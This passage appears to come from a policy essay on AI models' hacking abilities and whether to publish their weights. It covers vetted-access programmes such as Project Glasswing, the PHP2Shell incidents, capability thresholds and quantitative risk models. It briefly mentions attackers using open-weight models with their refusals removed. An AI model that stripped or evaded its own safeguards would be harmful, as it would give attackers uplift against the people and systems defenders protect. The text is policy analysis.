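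When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. When both search a lot, the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker little to use. If both sides put in equal effort, more searching starts to help the defender once each side finds half the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a long border has gaps until the defender has enough troops to fill them.

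In its simplest form, the model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers add some with every release.

More seriously, the formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose the attacker has found 50 of the 100 flaws and the software's maker has fixed 90. A customer who installs every update faces about 5 of the attacker's flaws, but one who never updates faces all 50. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that invest little in security, similarly points out that greater investment by both sides eventually favours defence only if the defenders do invest.

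### From a repair to a repaired machine

Browsers are close to the best case for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Most people then get the fixes through browser updates, with little effort.

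Fixes for much other software reach users more slowly. The makers of Plex, a program for streaming films from a home computer, fixed four flaws in early August 2026. Attackers were still using the flaws in October to install cryptocurrency miners, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. That month, developers also fixed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The official release covered versions 8.2 and later, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026). For some older versions, the developers published only corrections to the source code, which somebody else had to build into a usable program. PHP also runs inside the management pages of some firewalls, whose owners may not know they have a PHP server to update.

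Power stations and waterworks can be slower still, for the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give. If a model finds a thousand flaws in a control system that the operator can't shut down to fix them, the operator mainly learns how exposed the system is. The operator can still put the system behind a better firewall or disconnect it from the internet, which helps even against flaws nobody has found.

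In biology, finding the weakness first may help even less, because immunising everyone is much harder than sending out a software update. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Having better models than attackers, though useful in software, might therefore not produce a countermeasure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Defenders can do more with measures that don't depend on the specific pathogen, such as protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders, but governments have to buy or organise these well in advance.

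### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start. It offered its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

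Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million in usage costs and to give $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and health care, which the first group had mostly lacked. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

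The length of the head start depends on which open-weight model counts as comparable. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level. If he is right, the launch partners had about five months, from April until Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, and the water companies that joined in June had about three. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on hacking, level with closed models older than Mythos Preview. In that case, the head start had not yet ended.

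Finding flaws proved easier than checking and repairing them. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as probably serious by 22 May. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these by hand and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75.

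These figures come from the company that makes the model, but the last one doesn't make the programme look good. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had barely begun. It also says that maintainers, who are often volunteers, were overloaded, and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that used a weaker public Anthropic model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for an outside volunteer. A few more paid maintainers might have helped open-source software more than a better model.

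### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tries to measure what early access achieved. It compares 13 firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use Mythos because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models. The data cover the flaws that became public in each firm's products each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

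The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. If the participants' disclosures tripled while the other firms' rose by half, the participants' disclosures doubled relative to the others' (3 ÷ 1.5), and the estimated effect of access would be a 100% increase. Anything that changed both groups' disclosures in the same proportion does not affect the estimate.

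Mosk estimates that participants disclosed roughly 120% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend (0.784 on a logarithmic scale). That is about 36 more a month per firm, against an average of 29 before the launch. When participants are compared with 26 large firms from outside China that were not in the programme at its launch, the estimated increase is only about 40% (0.339 on the same scale) and is statistically weak.

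Anthropic picked firms whose software many others depend on, rather than choosing participants at random. Such firms have large security teams that might have searched much harder in 2026 anyway. Mosk finds no significant divergence between the two groups in the months before access, and no effect when he pretends that the programme began a year earlier. These checks are useful, but they can't rule out something that affected only large American firms in the spring of 2026. For example, the alarm about Mythos may have led their directors to approve bigger security budgets.

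The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison, because they averaged 0.6 disclosures a month before the launch and Chinese law restricts how they share information about flaws. The estimated increase falls to about 90% if Mosk keeps only the 27 large Chinese technology firms he identified by name, and rises to roughly 210% under a different statistical model. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, though the evidence that there was one is fairly strong.

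The 26 other large firms are a better match in size, and they could buy the best public American models. Those models scored about 40 on the ExploitBench test, compared with 57 for Mythos Preview and a little over 20 for GLM-5.2, one of the best models available to Chinese firms. So the 40% estimate may be closer to what Mythos added to tools that anyone in America could buy, while the 120% estimate may be closer to the effect of the gap between American and Chinese tools. But the smaller estimate covers only April and May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined the programme in June. The effect measured against the Chinese firms started small and grew, so the shorter period probably explains part of the difference.

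### Why more disclosures may not mean more safety

A flaw enters Mosk's data when someone has found it, checked it and decided to publish it, so a count of these flaws doesn't show how many remain. A firm might also disclose more flaws because it has written more bad code.

Mosk offers some evidence that the extra disclosures were valuable. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their expected number. The median time from reserving a flaw's identification number to publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not just releasing a backlog of old reports. The firms' own teams found about 32 flaws a month per firm, up from 4.

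The programme may also have helped firms outside it. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the participants' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They seem to have switched to code where they faced less competition. However, part of the fall may have begun before the launch, and the estimate rests on a small number of companies.

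The share of participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But both before and after the programme's launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the participants' flaws a month within three months of publication. A lower share doesn't help victims if the number of exploited flaws stays the same, as it would if 7 flaws in 400 were exploited one month and 7 in 700 another. Mosk calls the decline suggestive and attributes it to the added flaws being ones that attackers weren't using.

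These figures don't show that the programme failed either. Attackers had probably prepared most of their zero days before April, so any benefit would appear later. So few flaws were exploited that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. The programme had also found over 10,000 serious flaws by May, but most were still waiting for repair or publication, and the additional disclosures come to about 470 a month for all 13 firms.

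For a hospital, the most important step comes later, when its own staff install the update. Mosk's data don't cover that step, but they show that the participants fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before and that the main Linux distributors passed on those fixes as promptly as ever. The surge in discoveries therefore did not noticeably slow the release of fixes to the public.

### OpenAI's vetted defenders

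OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with thousands of security professionals. It has one tier for defenders, Daybreak Blue, and another for people who test systems by attacking them, Daybreak Red. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing CyberScoop and TechCrunch, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI offered a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. Users must pass extra identity checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request looks risky.

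OpenAI says the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, produced 948 more results and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per result. CyberScoop describes these as vulnerabilities for which the model wrote working attacks, whereas TechCrunch describes them as potential issues for which OpenAI prepared patches. A working attack proves that a flaw is real, but if TechCrunch's description is the right one, some of the 948 may turn out not to be flaws. CyberScoop also reports that the owners have patched all the flaws. If so, OpenAI avoided much of the delay Anthropic faced in May, perhaps because it also supplied the patches.

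Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Defenders can download the same models, so strictly speaking the limits only deny them the advantage of a better one. The complaint is stronger for defenders whose employers forbid unapproved models, or who can't afford the servers to run a large one. They may have only a hosted model that refuses to demonstrate an attack, while attackers have a weaker one that doesn't refuse.

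A company could relax the limits for the defensive tier, but that would also make the tier more useful to an intruder who steals a member's login. OpenAI has to decide how many defenders it is willing to inconvenience to keep out one such intruder. Its published figures don't include how many defenders the limits inconvenience or how many intruders they keep out.

### October 2026

Between 16 and 23 October, five serious incidents became public, and people online began calling the month "Black October". The best documented is PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that could let an outsider take control of a web server. Researchers at the company Calif found them and built working attacks in early August, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. They relied partly on their own expertise and partly on OpenAI's models, which they could use through an OpenAI programme for repairing open-source software.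 OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI.

People had suspected the weakness for years but thought it too complex to exploit, though accounts differ on whether the first warnings date from 2004 or 2024. One Wiz researcher said that no human attacker could have used it. AI clearly sped up the discovery, and it was defenders who made it. Three teams found the same flaws, which fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that similar tools lead to similar discoveries. This overlap favours defenders only if they repair the flaws before an attacker finds them too.

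Defenders nearly managed to prepare in time. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that details of the attack leaked well before the PHP developers released a fix on 21 October, and that volunteers did much of the repair work. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and eventually millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

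Few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. An attacker has to adapt the attack to each server, and Wiz saw no complete success in its data. The main exception is a campaign that took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream Research, which uncovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. When Hacktron tested how well models could adapt the attack to a new target, frontier models did it in hours, and the open models it tried all failed.

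AI's part in the other October incidents is less clear. Developers of the compression tool Brotli patched a critical flaw that month. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber developed and validated an attack on Brotli, but the attack may not have used the same flaw. The incident at eMudhra, a company that issues certificates vouching for websites, came from weak cryptographic keys that a researcher reported. Some online lists of the October incidents include a compromise of backup software that took place between April and July. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that these incidents have little in common, and that more disclosed flaws do not necessarily mean more successful attacks.

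### Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before October's disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and little seemed to have changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by this but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" is the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, at least for people who weren't expecting a turbulent period. He also gives more credit to safety advocates who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

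If GLM-5.3 really is comparable to Mythos, Lambert is right that some of the early warnings were too strong. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos.

But the months after GLM-5.3's release are a poor test of what would have happened in April. By then, the makers of the most widely used software had spent five months using Mythos to repair it. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, none of those flaws would have been repaired yet, and defenders would have started on the same day as attackers. Hacktron's test and Barry's estimate also suggest that GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos at the hardest work. And a month or two is a short time, since attackers were still profiting in October from the Plex flaws patched in August.

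### What each side can claim

People who want to keep dangerous models from rogue actors can argue that restricting access still kept a useful capability from them. In October, a criminal with only the open models that Hacktron tried would have struggled to adapt the PHP attack, while someone with a frontier model could have done it the same day. But supporters of restriction can't point to a disaster that followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

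The record best supports Toner's view that delay is worth having if people use it. Large software companies had an adaptation buffer of some months, during which they found a great many software flaws. The record also supports her warning about wasted time, since by late May maintainers had repaired only one in seven of the serious open-source flaws reported to them. Nobody has yet shown that the delay reduced attacks.

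Advocates of resilience can cite Cloudflare, which switched on protection against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. The protection worked against known attacks, whichever model the attacker had used. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and the water companies that joined two months late are a fair example of why. But Cloudflare needed early warning, and it had those nine hours partly because the people who first found the flaws were willing to keep quiet.

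Supporters of open release can say that an open-weight model with serious hacking skills has been public since about the end of August without the catastrophe some people predicted. They can also reasonably complain that Anthropic and OpenAI leave out some defenders. They have less evidence that open models made anyone safer. Calif and OpenAI found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's closed models, Wiz used its own models, and most of the repairs described here began with restricted models.

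None of these results carry over to biology. In Amodei's example of a weaponised virus, a defence takes years, so a five-month head start would cover only a small part of the time needed.

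## How the measurements combine into a risk assessment

Before deciding whether a model should be public, a government needs to know who would get it, how much it would help them and how well their targets could cope. Researchers measure these separately, and someone must then combine the results. Nuclear analysts have faced a similar task since the 1970s, when they began to judge how easily a country could use a civilian nuclear programme to make bombs.

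### Rating the paths to a bomb

The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) is a guide for designers of new kinds of reactor. Analysts start with a challenge, such as a government that secretly diverts fuel from a declared plant. They work out the system's response by tracing each path the government could take, from acquiring the material to processing it and building a weapon. They rate each path on six measures, most of which have some counterpart in AI.

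| Measure | Nuclear meaning | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the attempt fails for technical reasons | The same, for getting the model and for carrying out the attack |
| Cost | Yearly cost as a share of the country's military budget | Money for chips, staff or access |
| Time | Months or years from the first step until the material is ready | Time until the actor has a working model and can use it |
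| Material type | How useful the material is for a bomb | Roughly, what the model can do |
| Detection probability | Chance that inspectors notice | Useful for hosted models, theft and large computing clusters; close to zero for a download |
| Detection efficiency | Generating capacity covered by each day of inspection | Computing power covered by each day of inspection; no use for published weights |

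The time a path takes is the sum of the times its steps take. In the Forum's examples, seizing spent fuel from a store might take less than a month, and extracting plutonium might take another 3 to 12 months if the plant for it already exists. The whole path would then take between 3 and 13 months. Most of that range falls in the "low" resistance band of the Forum's example scale (three months to a year). Chances of failure combine differently, because a path fails if any of its steps fails. If one step fails 10% of the time and the next fails 50% of the time, independently, the path fails 55% of the time.

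For a gang that downloads a published model, the time and cost of acquiring it and the chance of detection would all rate "very low". Any remaining difficulty lies in using the model, for example to break into a computer system or grow a pathogen. An AI assessment therefore has to follow the path all the way to the harm, whereas nuclear analysts can usually stop once the material is ready. AI ratings would also go out of date sooner. The Forum expects its difficulty estimates to fall as countries learn, but a new open-weight model can lower the estimates for AI within hours.

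The Forum deliberately leaves the likelihood of an attempt to national threat assessments. Its ratings describe what would happen if a particular country or group made one. This makes sense for comparing two reactor designs, since the more resistant one is better whoever the attacker is. But such ratings are not enough for deciding whether to publish an AI model, because publication can change how many people try.

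The IAEA uses similar reasoning to decide what to inspect. According to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*, IAEA analysts identify the plausible paths by which a country could acquire weapons material, and set objectives for detecting the steps along each path. They had done this for 133 countries by the end of 2022. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes the process more consistent by giving each step a detection target and calculating the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections that would meet it.

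A similar approach could work for AI where there is something to inspect, such as a large training cluster. A government could list the ways a foreign company might assemble one, for example by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and check that it has a reasonable chance of noticing each. The approach would not help with a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can download them and there would be nothing useful to inspect.

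### Danger thresholds

AI developers mostly use a simpler method called a capability threshold, a rule that the developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the research group METR, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies. METR also found conditions for halting a model's deployment in 9 of the 12.

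The thresholds are hard to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for hacking if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale", so the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic postponed defining a hacking threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for hacking ability.

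A few developers have used numbers to define cyber risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) mentions the company Magic, whose threshold is a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and Meta, which refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this figure for unknown reasons.

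Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that outsiders could check. A model would reach the lowest level by completing "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack that AISI uses, within 100 million tokens. No model from before 2026 had done so, but GPT-5.5 then completed it in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. The rule needs a token limit because models do better with more tokens, and AISI found no point in its tests at which the improvement stopped.

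Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is intended to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that completes the attack only 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of meeting this requirement in ten runs.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs in the joint British and American test. If the testers used the same token limit, it also crosses the threshold. But the developer of an open-weight model can do little about the danger unless it tests the model against the threshold before publishing it.

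Crossing a threshold shows that a model has an ability, but not how many people would misuse that ability, how much damage they would do or whether the required safeguards are strong enough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) stresses that we can't tell how much a safeguard has reduced a risk unless we measure the risk itself.

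### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI and other organisations built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage, because the attacker has to pass them all. Modest help at each stage can therefore raise it a lot. If an attack has five stages and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of passing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%.

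The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if AI could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the full set of scenarios the researchers had a language model answer in the role of five different experts. A computer then drew random values from each expert's range thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

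In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected yearly losses. Expected losses fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average, so part of the fall is probably an artefact.

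The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large. The human estimates weren't entirely reliable either. One expert, apparently without noticing, put the number of attackers with AI at a third of the starting figure for attackers without it.

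Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI, so they can't show how risk changes when a developer publishes a model instead of hosting it. The estimates are already old, too. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so the benchmark leaves little room to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

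Anterola and colleagues add the missing factor for access. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and estimate how much attackers would add if anyone could pay to use a model like Mythos Preview. They then multiply the added harm by the access factor, which is lower for vetted access and can be higher for open weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

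Some parts of this conclusion are better supported than others. The estimate of $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but even the lowest figure implies about $13 billion of added harm, well above the limit. The numbers for different kinds of release are much less well supported, because Anterola and colleagues chose them by judgement. Nobody has published good figures for how often attackers get through identity checks or escape monitoring. The $1 billion limit is also an awkward comparison, since they took it from a Californian law where it refers to a single incident, not a yearly total. When they tried the same method on biology, they found too little evidence to produce a figure.

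### Asking 272 experts

When data are this scarce, researchers can ask experts for their judgment. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses by 2030.

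For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

The 21% is an average across experts who, according to Saeri and colleagues, disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. The same average could come from 80 people who say 5% and 20 who say 85%. Many of the experts volunteered, and they rated only the risks in their own field, which may have attracted worried people. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The format may explain some of this, because people asked to spread 100 points over five levels may well put a few on the last level.

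The definition of "catastrophic" matters at least as much. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI could add $100 billion in one year by making it 20% worse. An expert who expects a lot of ordinary fraud and one who expects an engineered plague could therefore both answer "catastrophic". The definition also covers autonomous weapons built by governments, which have little to do with open weights. The experts never compared the effects and costs of particular measures, so the fall from 21% to 12% is not evidence for any one of them, such as a ban on publishing certain models.

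### A hypothetical release

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measurements combine. Suppose 200 actors would attempt a certain kind of attack in a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without a new model and a 0.5% chance with it. The developer can either offer the model through a vetted service, which 5% of the actors get into, or publish the weights, which 80% of them obtain and can run.

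If N is the number of actors, a the share with access, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without and with the model, then

expected successes = N × [p₀ + a × (p₁ − p₀)].

With no model, this gives 200 × 0.001 = 0.20 expected successes a year and an 18% chance of at least one. With the vetted service, 10 actors have a 0.5% chance of success and 190 have a 0.1% chance, which gives 0.24 expected successes and a 21% chance of at least one. With published weights, 160 actors have the 0.5% chance and 40 have the 0.1% chance, which gives 0.84 expected successes and a 57% chance of at least one.

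| Case | Expected successes in the year | With all success rates halved |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Vetted service only | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Published weights | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Vetted service, but another company publishes an equal model after six months | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Publishing the model adds 0.60 successes compared with offering it through the vetted service. But if another company is going to publish an equally capable model in six months, the actors will have one for half the year whatever the first developer does, so the first developer's decision to publish adds only 0.30.

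The last column shows the effect of better defences, such as faster repairs or screening of DNA orders, that halve everyone's chance of success. They reduce the risk in every row, including the risk from people who don't use the model. If nobody else publishes, withholding the weights reduces the risk more than the defences do (to 0.24, against 0.42). If another company publishes after six months, the defences reduce it more (to 0.42, against 0.54). The two are equally effective if the other company takes about eight and a half months, which is within the range of recent estimates of how far open-weight models are behind. In the second year, only the defences would still reduce the risk.

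### The inputs that matter most

Publication adds N × (difference in access) × (p₁ − p₀), multiplied by the fraction of the year before someone else publishes. An error in any factor changes the result in proportion.

| Input | Alternative values | What publication adds, instead of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 20 or 2,000 | 0.06 or 6.0 |
| Success rate with the model | 0.14% or 1% | 0.06 or 1.35 |
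| Share who get into the vetted service | 1% or 20% | 0.63 or 0.48 |
| Share who obtain and can run published weights | 40% or 100% | 0.28 or 0.76 |
| Time until someone else publishes an equal model | One month or six months | 0.05 or 0.30 |

The 0.14% corresponds to the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for novices in a laboratory. Their trial gives a rough range for the people and models it tested, and AISI and others have measured how soon open-weight models catch up. There is no comparable measurement of the number of actors. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals don't report how many they are or how often they fail, and their experts disagreed much more about such quantities than about probabilities. The record of mass murder is too short to show whether there are 20 serious would-be attackers or 200. Bostrom's guess implies that over 8,000 people might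 want to cause mass destruction, but most people who want to do something terrible never attempt it.

The number of people who try may also depend on the decision to publish. If publication encourages another 100 people to try, expected successes rise to 1.26, and publication adds 1.02 instead of 0.60.

Skill is just as important, and averages can hide it. Suppose that 190 of the 200 actors never succeed, with or without the model. The other ten are skilled, and the model raises their chance of success from 2% to 10%. The averages for all 200 are still 0.1% and 0.5%. If the ten actors who get into the vetted service are the ten skilled ones, perhaps because they know how to use stolen accounts, the service already leads to 1.0 expected successes, and publication adds none. If none of the skilled actors gets in and all of them download the published weights, publication adds 0.8 expected successes.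 With the same averages, publication could therefore add no risk or more risk than the original calculation suggested.

An assessment therefore needs to describe groups of actors separately, and few assessments do this well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that each main method of testing for misuse contains assumptions about who the attacker is, and that results can depend on who takes part and what resources they have. A trial with biology students can provide p₁ for people like them, but someone still has to estimate how many would-be attackers resemble those students.

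### False precision

One objection to all these methods is that they make guesswork look like measurement. An essay in Breakthrough Journal criticises "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe and calls for examining the actual pathways and assumptions behind them. It was written by two people who claim no expertise in AI and have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental disaster. They cite a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas. They reasonably ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

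The criticism is fair to figures such as the 21%, which came from people's judgement without an agreed pathway behind it. It is less fair to the model by Murray and colleagues, which sets out the pathway stage by stage. They reply that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. For example, if one person calls a release "risky" and another calls it "acceptable", filling in the formula above may show that they agree about the model's abilities but that one assumes 20 attackers and the other 2,000. Murray and colleagues add that nuclear power and aviation also moved over time from describing risk in words to estimating it in numbers. Those industries had many more recorded failures to learn from, though, so the precedent shows that numbers can become useful but doesn't show that the current estimates for AI already are.

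This reply works best for people who read the whole risk model. A minister would learn more from hearing "somewhere between 0.06 and 6 attacks, depending mostly on how many people would try" than from hearing only "0.60 attacks". But leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guess, because a developer who publishes an AI model when the danger seems small has also estimated how many people would misuse it and how well, even if nobody wrote the estimate down.

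### What withholding costs

An estimate of harm, however accurate, has to be weighed against the benefits of publishing the model. The public loses almost nothing by being denied plutonium, because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for it. But when a general-purpose model is withheld, schools, laboratories and small companies have to pay more for something similar or do without. Reactor designers face the same trade-off. The Generation IV goals list resistance to proliferation and attack beside economics, safety and sustainability, since even a reactor that couldn't be misused would be of little value if it were too expensive to build.

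Suppose that publishing the model in the example would bring $2 billion a year in benefits beyond those of the vetted service, but would also add 0.60 successful attacks a year. Publication is worthwhile, on average, if a successful attack does less than about $3.3 billion of damage ($2 billion ÷ 0.60). The benefits probably exceed the expected damage if a successful attack means a week's disruption at a few companies, but they fall far short if it means a pandemic. Halving all the success rates raises the break-even point to about $6.7 billion, so a society that defends itself well can justify publishing more.

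Publishing a model matters less if someone else will soon publish an equally capable one, as developers often say, but in this calculation it is no more justified unless the benefits arrive faster than the harms. If an equal model appears after six months, the first developer's decision adds 0.30 attacks instead of 0.60, but it also brings only $1 billion of benefits instead of $2 billion, because users would have had the other model for the rest of the year. The break-even point is still about $3.3 billion.

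Hospitals and software companies can also use a published model to defend themselves, and the assessment should count this benefit as a reduction in attackers' success rates. Publication would lead to no more successful attacks than the vetted service only if defenders' use of the published model cut attackers' success by about 71%, from 0.84 to 0.24. A cut that large might be possible for attacks on web browsers, but it is hard to imagine for engineered viruses.

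Expressing both benefits and harms in money also hides the question of whether the risk is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. The people who save money with a free model are mostly not the people who would die in an attack, and many would refuse to accept a small chance of a million deaths in exchange for cheaper software, even if the average benefit outweighed the average harm. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and treat how much of it is acceptable as a partly moral question. They argue that under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's engineers and managers should find out what society as a whole would accept rather than settle the moral part themselves. In older industries, developers can often look this up in a technical standard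 that lawmakers have approved, but no such standard exists yet for the most capable AI models.
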